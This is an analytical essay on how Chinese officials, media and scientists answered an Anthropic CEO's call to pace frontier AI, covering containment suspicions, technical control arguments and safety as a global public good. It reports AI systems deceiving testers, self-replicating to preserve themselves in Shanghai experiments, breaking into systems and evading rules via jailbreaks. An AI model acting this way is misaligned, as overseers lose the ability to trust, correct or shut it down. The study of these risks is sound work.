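The foreign ministry gave the mildest answer. On 14 September, when a journalist asked about the essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Guo called on all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. In the published remarks, he did not mention Anthropic's profits or say whether the danger was real.

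The *Global Times* had been much blunter in an editorial the day before. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". A longer extract in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), from the news agency Reuters, accuses Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut it out of global AI governance. The editors add that excluding China from AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely. This argument against containment makes little sense if they thought the risk imaginary.

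The commerce ministry's complaint about American hegemony in AI was a response to a specific accusation against Chinese firms, and is not evidence that the ministry regards warnings about AI risk as a plot. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", but the ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), its spokesperson was responding to American announcements that accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported the statement that evening, also as a reply about distillation. The *Global Times* seems to have repeated the statement in its coverage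 of Amodei, which would explain the confusion.

### The experts in the Global Times

Between 13 and 16 September, *Global Times* reporters gathered comments from at least seven people. Most of them study telecommunications, trade or international relations.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, saw the warnings as an attempt at containment. He told Qi that a leader wants everyone else to slow down when it finds it harder to stay ahead. He predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a story investors tell to protect themselves, and a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said Americans expect other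 countries to treat them as they would treat others, so they assume that anyone who overtakes them will push them down.

Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, saw a contradiction in Amodei's essay. He told the *Global Times* that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation but also asks for restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American policy institute, made a similar point to the Associated Press without accusing anyone of bad faith. She asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China to work with it on safety while it limits China's access to computing power.

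Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, argued that technology companies gain in the short term from making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. Companies could benefit in this way without a government plan or any hostility to China. Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

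Much of the rest of the *Global Times* report repeats American and British criticism, which was easy to find. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, for example, complained that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf saw no reason to let the AI industry police itself.

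### Distrust that does not start with the essay

Washington and Beijing were preparing to resume official talks on AI safety when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026) reported the warning in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, two days before Amodei's essay came out. Thorbecke infers that officials share this fear because they have watched Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls. That is plausible, but the warning did not come from a ministry, and state media often go further than diplomats.

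Her other evidence comes from Xi Jinping, who said in July that the world must keep AI under human control and, in the same remarks, opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He evidently held both positions at once, as did many of the commentators who replied to Amodei.

China's AI engineers have their own reasons for distrust. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that had gone viral in China. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI models run quickly on chips, and expected AI to match his work within a year. He thought society might end up with either communism or something like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies own almost everything. He asked readers to guess which it would be if Anthropic controlled the best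 AI forever. He wanted companies to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that.

Liu Shengyu was not complacent about AI. He said that people seemed fixated on destroying themselves and that he had to join the arms race because other companies would go ahead without him. He feared what would happen depending on who owned the technology, and an American program to slow Chinese laboratories would add to that fear. A scientist could not persuade him that loss of control matters by telling him that AI is powerful, because he already believes it.

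Other Chinese sceptics don't think the danger is close. Lily Kuo's *New York Times* report, published in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), contrasted Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable machine with the likely response in Beijing, which would be to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. Someone who thinks this would work can dismiss the warnings without suspecting American motives. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) also found a different emphasis at the top of the security services. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's. It did not mention human extinction, and its leading concern was the threat to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations.

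### Is the leader asking only others to slow down?

The first premise is true of Amodei. Anthropic was among the leaders, and American companies were ahead of Chinese ones, though perhaps not by much. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and a JPMorgan analysis that described Chinese open-weight models as close to the American frontier and much cheaper to run. A small and shrinking lead is a strong reason to want a slowdown, but Americans could easily lose that lead if they alone slowed down.

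The second premise doesn't fit the essay well. Amodei's first step applied to Anthropic immediately, and he asked governments to require it of the other leading companies. His second step would limit companies in democratic countries. Neither step would have slowed Chinese laboratories, which might even have gained from the extra safety research. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre in Washington, says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security.

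Ma could reply that evaluators in an office do not slow anyone down, and so far he would have a point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. It also proposed a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and described voluntary first steps that Anthropic had taken towards such a law. This is more than talk, but only a clear case of a leading company letting a rival overtake it for the sake of safety would prove Ma wrong, and this isn't yet one.

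So the argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the evidence for it is very good. Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to widen America's lead, and that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The critics were right that the package would hold China back and that Amodei intended it to.

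Amodei's own reasoning treats export controls as a way to make time for safety work, whereas critics think the safety warning is there to win support for the controls. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on extra safety work before a Chinese competitor catches up. If chip controls stretch the lead to eighteen months, they can spend up to eighteen. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted any slowdown by democracies to go no further than their lead allowed, which fits this reasoning.

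Amodei may well be sincere, but a Chinese laboratory gets fewer chips either way. It is also being asked to accept that America should be careful at China's expense, which a Chinese official could refuse to do even while believing everything Amodei wrote about rogue agents.

The containment reading is wrong when it treats Anthropic and the American government as a single actor. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown within days, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic and the government had also been in open conflict earlier in the year. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that on the day Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories, the defence secretary summoned the company to the Pentagon and demanded that it remove its model's safeguards for military use. Trump then barred it from federal contracts.

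*Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June Washington told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its best models. Anthropic took the models offline everywhere because it had no practical way to check its users' nationality. Wang and Zhang treat this as Cold War behaviour by the United States, which is fair, but the order also hurt the company it was supposed to protect.

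### A self-interested witness can be right

If the critics are right about Amodei's motives, his claims are weaker evidence when they rely on his word. Readers should discount his forecast that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within a year, because he has shares to sell. The evidence for the attack on Hugging Face does not rely on his word. The attack happened at a competitor, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated it.

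*Global Times* reporters drew the same distinction, perhaps without meaning to. Chen's article appeared one day after the "Cold War playbook" editorial, under a subheading to the effect that even the winner of the AI race could not escape the risks. It lists four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. It presents these as signs that advanced systems are starting to go beyond their developers' limits. The companies made these disclosures themselves, so Liu Shaoshan's point about exaggeration applies to them too. But the newspaper evidently thought an American company could report a real danger and exploit it at the same time.

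Motive matters much more when it comes to the remedy. Amodei's main examples of AI escaping control involve American systems. An American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he saw recursive self-improvement starting at American companies, including his own. These examples support restraints on American laboratories, but they do not by themselves justify keeping chips from Chinese ones. To justify that, Amodei must also claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, which is a claim about governments rather than about whether engineers can control their machines. A reader in Beijing can consistently accept the warning about losing control of AI and reject the claim about a Chinese lead.

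### Does the argument fit the scientists' statements?

The argument fits the IDAIS statements much less well than it fits Amodei. Most of the signatories are academics, and many of them work in China, the country the warnings are supposedly meant to contain. The first premise fits the CAIS statement better, because the heads of the leading American laboratories signed it, but the rest of the argument doesn't apply because the statement proposes no rules or measures.

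The dialogues proposed rules that would apply to developers everywhere. Registration, audits and safety cases would be required once a system passes a certain level of capability, which the leading companies usually reach first. The signatories never asked for chips to be kept from China. At Venice they asked states to separate cooperation on safety from competition over capabilities, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei did.

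The demands to delay open-weight models and to make an audit a condition of market access could still fall harder on Chinese companies. The signatories may have had good safety reasons for both demands, but a suspicious reader could use the demands to revive the second premise without claiming that Yao or Xue wanted to help America.

Another argument for the suspicion doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Xin Qiang, a scholar of American affairs at Fudan, told the *Global Times* that AI governance must not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". Even a rule that treats all countries alike could do this. The American legal scholar Peter Salib concludes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress if China won't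 agree to a mutual deal, which would strongly support the view that AI safety is a way to contain China.

A neutral rule may or may not preserve a country's lead, depending on what the rule limits. If one country is six months ahead and both agree to work at half speed, the country behind needs a year to reach the leader's current position, so the lead doubles in time. A fixed ceiling on capability, like the pause letter's, can eliminate the lead. If the leader has just reached the ceiling, the country behind catches up six months later.

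Amodei's second step is a limit on speed. The IDAIS red lines mostly limit what a system may be able to do, as does the prohibition on superintelligence that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in 2025. If either the red lines or the prohibition held, it would help the country that is behind catch up. A Chinese strategist who cared only about national advantage might have reason to support them if inspectors could tell whether the Americans had stopped.

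None of this shows how the signatories themselves answer the charge. *Global Times*, Reuters and the Associated Press do not quote Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng or Xue in their reports on Amodei's essay. The closest they came was quoting Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, where three of the four also work. Xiao repeated the capture reading, saying that Anthropic wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect its competitive advantage. Evidently, scholars at the institution most closely involved in the dialogues can publicly distrust an American company's warning. The Venice request to separate safety from rivalry could be read as a reply to the suspicion, but the signatories did not present it as one.

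## Presenting the danger as a technical problem of control

In July 2025 Andrew Yao told the business news outlet Yicai that he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, was coming faster than anticipated (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He was worried because AI lacks the "theoretical guarantees" of traditional algorithm design, a technical reason that had nothing to do with America.

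Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, a field in which a guarantee requires a proof. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, including lists nobody has tried, but nobody can prove anything comparable about the behaviour of a large language model. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its answers look right, then test it in the situations they thought of, but people will use it in many others.

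### Why deception makes testing harder

A month earlier Yao had warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". The warning appeared in the *South China Morning Post* and is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Yao also called for attention to "existential risks".

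Yao may never have joined the two remarks into one argument, but together they are stronger than either is alone:

1. AI systems may soon become more capable than the people who supervise them.
2. No proof shows how such a system will behave, so its developers have to rely on tests.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system will deceive people, including the people who test it.
4. So when a system passes its tests, it may be safe, or it may have fooled the testers.

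The third step is the most open to dispute, because intelligence gives a model the ability to deceive but no obvious reason to do so. One possible reason is that developers reward models for answers that people approve of, and a model that can predict what its testers hope to see can win approval without deserving it. Yann LeCun argued in Beijing in 2023 that designers can keep systems safe by setting their goals properly. The Shanghai statement, which Yao signed a month after his warning, addresses more than ability, since it attributes both a capability and a propensity to deceive to some existing systems.

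In the Yicai interview, Yao was more cautious about loss of control than about guarantees. He said "several experts" had argued that people may find it hard to control AI once it becomes smarter than they are. He proposed safety governance as the remedy and recommended Shanghai as a place that could attract foreign specialists to work on it. He also said that good governance could give people everywhere better lives.

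The Shanghai statement calls for research on systems that are safe by design, which is the remedy that best fits his reasoning. If engineers could prove that a system's design rules out certain behaviour, they wouldn't need to rely on how it behaves in a test.

Yao did not offer this argument as a reply to people who think AI safety serves the West, and the published interview doesn't mention them. It is an inference that his argument helps to answer them. But it is hard to call the argument foreign, because nobody in China or the West has found the missing proof.

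Other Chinese scientists reasoned this way before the international statements existed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, describes a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, then a leader of the Beijing Academy of AI, and six other researchers. They traced the risks of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called the "uncontrollability of consciousness". The essayist found the paper muddled, partly because it uses "consciousness" both for something AGI should develop and for something that would help AGI escape control. The researchers published it a year before Washington restricted chip exports, so they can't have been responding to that policy.

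Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, went further in a speech in 2022. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines’ intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks already behave in ways their makers can't explain or reliably direct. This is a much weaker claim than Yao's, and a listener can accept it without believing in superintelligence. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems, so a suspicious reader could question a Chinese company's motives here too.

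### Zhang Ya-Qin and the Singapore agenda

Zhang Ya-Qin has backed the same approach in a longer and more practical document. He and Yao are on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute. It divides the work into four areas:

- **Risk assessment**, which includes tests of systems, predictions of their effects on society, and estimates of the risk of loss of control.
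- **Development**, in which engineers specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it works as specified.
- **Control**, which covers monitoring and intervention once a system exists, with a separate part on highly capable systems.
- **Societal resilience**, which covers monitoring of AI across society and the response to incidents.

People can prepare for an AI system escaping control without deciding how likely human extinction is. If an AI agent managed a data centre, its developers might specify that it must never copy itself to outside machines, and then try to verify that it can't. In case they were wrong, the operator would watch its network traffic and keep a way to cut it off. If it escaped anyway, other organisations would need to hear about it quickly and know what to do.

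The agenda's subtitle refers to building a "trustworthy, reliable and secure AI ecosystem", which makes safety sound like part of a healthy industry. That suits Zhang, a former president of Baidu who later founded an institute for AI industry research, and helps explain how he can sign warnings about extinction without seeming hostile to the business he comes from. But a steering committee with many members has to compromise, so the agenda is good evidence of what Zhang will support and much weaker evidence of what he thinks is most urgent. He also did not present it as an answer to the containment reading.

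### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen has turned the technical approach into a slogan. At the World AI Conference in 2024 he proposed what he calls the AI-45° Law, that AI safety and capabilities should advance at the same pace. He often complains that work on safety lags behind. Before he became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI work at the Chinese e-commerce company JD.com.

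The name comes from a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. If both improve equally, the line rises at 45 degrees. If developers make their models much more capable but only slightly safer, the line is flatter. Read literally, the law also rules out a steeper line, which would mean that safety was improving faster than capability. So Zhou asks for balance, and an official who wants growth can agree with him without feeling accused.

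The graph's axes have no agreed units. If capability is a model's score in a programming exam and safety is the share of dangerous requests it refuses, nobody knows whether ten points on one are equivalent to ten points on the other. Anyone can turn any steadily rising line into a 45-degree one by stretching an axis. The law therefore means little until people agree on what to measure.

Zhou's laboratory has tried to supply the measures. According to AI Safety in China, he proposed a scale of AGI from L1 to L5 in July 2025, with safety standards attached. At L4, which he calls "Architect", a system can outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many domains. Zhou thinks such a system should be able to reflect on its own conduct as it evolves.

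The laboratory and Concordia AI also published a risk management framework for developers. It sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings, in areas including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI. A companion report tested 18 leading models against these lines. The lines are more useful than the graph because a developer can check whether a model has crossed one without first agreeing on how much safety matches a given level of capability.

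The paper that introduced the law also sorts safety techniques into a three-layer "Causal Ladder". The bottom layer contains techniques that make a model roughly follow human values, such as further training on good examples. The middle layer contains techniques that let people inspect a system and intervene in it. In the top layer, a system examines its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of what people value. According to the paper, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had already partly reached the top layer.

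*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is sympathetic to Zhou but doubtful about the ladder. Its author notes that similar training methods end up in different layers. Some entries, such as interpreting a model's internal mechanisms, are research goals, not tools engineers can use today. The author concludes that the ladder identifies useful areas of work but isn't a plan for making AGI safe.

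The laboratory's SafeWork projects similarly fall short of Zhou's ambition to "make safe AI" rather than make AI safe afterwards. Its model SafeWork-R1 learns to reason about safety through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Its developers say this gives the model "intrinsic" safety reasoning, but the essayist couldn't see how the training differed fundamentally from the standard method for leading models.

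Another project, SafeWork-V1, uses mathematical proofs about the computer code that an AI agent writes. These could show that one program does what it should, but they don't provide the guarantee that Yao finds missing, because the agent that wrote the program could remain as unpredictable as before.

Zhou does at least fund the work he calls for. The essayist says Zhou's laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China, and has done much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

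### Do AI agents copy themselves?

One of these tests concerned self-replication, the subject of the first Beijing red line. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory put AI agents into two situations where they might copy themselves spontaneously. In one, demand on a computer system suddenly rose, and an agent could copy itself to keep up with its monitoring work. In the other, the agent was losing the computing resources it ran on.

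The researchers divided self-replication into four stages. The agent had to recognise that the situation called for action, form an intention to replicate, create a working copy, and check that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

An agent that copies itself because its resources are shrinking is more alarming than one that does so to meet rising demand, because it looks more like it is trying to preserve itself. Ordinary cloud software also adds copies when demand rises, and an operator may welcome this, so the danger in that case comes from copying without permission or without limit. Concordia AI's figure doesn't separate the two cases.

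A test of inclination needs to be paired with a test of ability. In the third quarter of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether the five best-performing models could replicate themselves. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access to them. The institute warned that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate of its own accord.

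The British and Chinese results are compatible, and together they suggest that in 2025 many models tended to copy themselves in a laboratory but would have had trouble surviving outside it. This was somewhat reassuring at the time, but it is less so since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed what a large group of agents could do outside its test environment.

The Shanghai experiment is one of many. By the spring of 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems, and 11 groups accounted for a large share of them. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks, and Zeng Yi is the last of its 21 authors.

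In the same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state research institute that had two signatories in Shanghai, revised its safety tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the tests now cover deception, loss of control and models' self-awareness, as well as harmful content, which was Chinese regulators' first concern.

### What Concordia's monitoring found

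Single experiments do not show whether models are getting safer over time, so Concordia AI uses a platform to track models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the platform's first report, calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform scores models on capability and safety and publishes risk indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

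In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index that any model had reached rose in all four areas:

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures describe the worst model so far, so they can rise even while most other models improve. A 50 per cent rise in an index also does not mean that a disaster has become 50 per cent more likely.

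The report's comparison between reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and other models is more useful for judging Zhou's law. The reasoning models scored far higher on capability but about the same on safety, which would appear as an almost flat line on Zhou's graph.

Concordia had to measure the risk of loss of control indirectly, since no model had yet taken control of anything. One of its measures was honesty, because a model that lies may also hide its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30 per cent of all the models tested scored below 50. These scores, from tests that Chinese researchers ran, give some support to Yao's warning about deception, but they do not prove that models plot against their developers.

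Safeguards against misuse were poor as well. Only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful requests in one biological test, and 35 per cent refused fewer than 20 per cent. On a test that used 31 ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules, 40 per cent of models scored above 80.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in the first quarter, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so part of the increase may come from changes in the tests.

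It makes sense that misuse safeguards would improve first, because a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, count the refusals and train it again. Chinese developers have practice at this because the regulator expects their models to handle politically sensitive questions correctly. Loss of control is harder to train away, since the developer has to find out what a model would do over a long task with no sign that anyone is checking. If Yao is right about deception, tests for this will reveal less as models improve.

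### What Chinese data adds to the argument

Domestic experiments are a good answer to the suspicion about motives. Dario Amodei's commercial interests may be a reason to distrust his forecasts, but they don't affect whether a model copies itself on a computer in Shanghai. A Chinese engineer who doubts the result can repeat the experiment, with Chinese models if necessary, so Chinese scientists don't have to vouch for the sincerity of an American executive.

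The results in Concordia's first report also don't clearly favor either country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. Risk indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax peaked early in three of the four areas and then improved. But the model with the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk was Grok, from Elon Musk's American company xAI. A nationalist reader may dislike Anthropic's strong ranking, but the results as a whole would make poor propaganda for either side.

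Officials can use home-grown ideas more easily than foreign ones. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, spoke at CnAISDA's conference session. According to AI Safety in China, he presented Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about the safety of advanced AI. He could hardly have described the pause letter that way, though its demand was much easier to measure.

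The ideas are less Chinese than the data, however. The Shanghai framework resembles the ones that Western developers use, and the top layer of the Causal Ladder has much in common with the way Anthropic and others train models to check their own answers against written principles. Someone determined to find Western influence can point to these similarities. They are a weak objection to an experiment, since Chinese engineers use foreign mathematics every day, but they mean the signatories can't base their case on national origin alone.

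### What tests cannot settle

Measuring deception in a test does not settle how much a government should worry about it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority, because its authors thought it unlikely in the near term. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) similarly judged that diplomatic proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in China, and that joint work against criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Concordia's data suggest that safeguards are already improving in the latter area.

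An article on the website of CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, makes a more basic objection. It argues that climate scientists have measurable indicators and broad agreement, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Each power therefore favours the risks that suit it, according to the article, and American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

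The article is right that researchers can't choose between such different harms by measuring them, but it overstates how little anyone can know. Whether a model deceives its testers is a factual question, and researchers can answer it without first deciding whether deception matters more than unemployment.

Engineers also tend to leave out who controls the AI. An agent that always obeys its operator and never resists a shutdown would satisfy most of the demands in this section, whether the operator was a hospital, a secret police force or a company that owned most of the economy. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, feared a world in which Anthropic controlled the best AI forever, and a proof that Anthropic's control was perfect would not address that fear.

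The official vocabulary makes the omission easy to miss, because "controllable" can also mean under the state's control. When a scientist asks for controllable AI, officials may agree at once but mean something else. Xi Jinping was clearer at the 2026 World AI Conference, where he spoke of "loss of control" (失控). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference thought this was new, and that Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong.

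There may also be no technical solution, or researchers may not find one in time. Zhang Bo has often said that intelligence and control conflict, because people who want intelligent machines have to give them some freedom and initiative. If he is right, a fully obedient system would be less useful, and developers would be under constant pressure to relax their control over it.

Yao's public reasoning does not obviously account for this possibility. In the Yicai interview, he promised better lives if safety governance works, but did not discuss what should happen if it fails. Three months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which is one answer. Zhou's law also implies an answer. If safety against loss of control has stopped improving, capability must stop improving too to stay on a 45-degree line.

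## Presenting safety as a common good among equal countries

Even if engineers found a way to keep advanced AI under control, governments would still have to agree on who writes the rules and who may use the tools. This problem is central to Zeng Yi's case. He argues that AI endangers every country, so every country should help govern it through the United Nations.

### Zeng's warning to the Security Council

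Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the UN Security Council in July 2023, according to the Council's record of the meeting. *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, contains the text of Zeng's speech.

Zeng told the Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short term and the long term. In the short term, he said, people have no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the AI does not understand life or death. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought doing so might take decades.

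The short-term danger Zeng described is almost the opposite of the one that worries Andrew Yao. Yao expects AI to become intelligent enough to deceive people, while Zeng said that current systems only seem intelligent and so can't be trusted to make decisions. Zeng's worry is reasonable, but he didn't explain how a system that exploits human weakness would end up killing everyone. The likeliest route in his speech is through weapons. He wanted people to keep control of every weapon that uses AI and to make all final decisions about nuclear weapons. He also warned against overloading the people in charge, who would have no real control if they were so exhausted that they approved whatever the machine recommended.

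His long-term argument is stronger. MIRI quotes an interview from March 2024 in which Zeng said that a superintelligence will see people "as humans see ants". In his speech he had suggested that people may need to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment, and that this would "require all humans to work together". He did not connect the two remarks, but a likely connection is that people who mistreat weaker creatures are badly placed to persuade a stronger one to be kind. If that is his reasoning, cooperation between countries is part of the remedy itself. A sceptic could fairly reply that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would learn its morals from human example.

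Zeng wanted the Council to consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security, because he thought scientists could agree more easily than diplomats. He said the UN must play a central role in a framework for AI, "leaving no one behind".

The *Global Times* published the speech the next day. Three years later it called Dario Amodei's warning a "Cold War playbook". Its editors evidently did not object to a warning about extinction when a Chinese scientist gave it at the UN and asked for nothing that would hold China back.

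By then Zeng had signed the CAIS statement and, according to MIRI, the pause letter. In his speech he mentions neither, and he does not address the suspicion that such statements serve the West. But the speech is the best guide to why he signed them. His view has changed little since. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do so.

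### What a public good is

The signatories use an economics term, "global public good", for safety that everyone shares. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines such a good by two properties. One country's use of it leaves just as much for the others, and no country can keep another from enjoying it. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are examples. Ocean fish lack the first property because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest, and academic journals lack the second because publishers can lock out anyone who doesn't pay. Economists call goods like journals club goods.

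Public goods are hard to fund. Suppose a reliable test for dangerous AI would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $300 million, but no country would spend $100 million to gain $30 million, and each would rather let the others pay. Companies have the same problem. A developer bears the whole cost of its safety work, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products.

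But if one country is so exposed to the danger that the test is worth $150 million to it, that country will pay for the test alone, and the other nine will get it for nothing. Blomquist and colleagues think a great power might supply AI safety in this way, by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological advantages. This is close to the containment reading, although nobody in the example has to be lying about the danger. A country that wants a say in the standards therefore has a reason to help pay for them.

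### From Shanghai to Venice

In July 2024, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers published the report "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". According to Sheehan, they wanted governments to treat the results of safety research, including risk assessment tools and resource libraries, as public goods. Governments would fund the research and distribute the results through an international network of safety institutions.

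Their proposal for sharing was quite modest. A laboratory in Brazil could use a Shanghai test for hacking ability without getting the model it was meant to test, and Shanghai would lose nothing. According to Blomquist and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the report, it also covered reliability and fairness.

The signatories in Venice applied the idea to the most advanced systems and to catastrophe. They wanted to share methods for making AI safe and for checking it, so that one government could confirm what another said about its models. The Shanghai report came out two months before the Venice statement and may have made the economic term more familiar in China, where it then appeared in the translation of the statement. But the Ditchley signatories had already called AI safety "a global public good" in English in October 2023, so the Venice statement need not have taken the idea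 from the Shanghai report, and neither country can claim it as its own.

The Venice signatories hoped that states, philanthropists, companies and experts would all contribute to the new funds for safety and verification research. The published versions of their recommendations differ on the amount. The version in Gardels's article for the magazine Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, sets a target of a third of AI research and development, while the one Tsinghua AIR published gives only "a significant fraction". Gardels may have worked from an earlier draft. Neither version specifies how countries would divide the cost, which is usually the hardest part of paying for a public good.

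### Why sharing answers the containment reading

Containing a rival means withholding something from it or putting it at a disadvantage, whereas a country benefits when its rival shares in a public good. Sheehan gives the example of the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. American leaders wanted a weaker Soviet Union, but they did not want its warheads to go off by mistake. If AI could escape human control, the United States and China would each have the same reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful.

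Presenting safety as a common good among equal countries is a good answer to the suspicion that AI safety serves the West, although the signatories did not present it as a reply. It also gives people in China a way to test American intentions. An American who says that AI threatens all humanity but refuses to share safety tools with China either does not believe the warning or thinks the drawbacks of sharing are too great.

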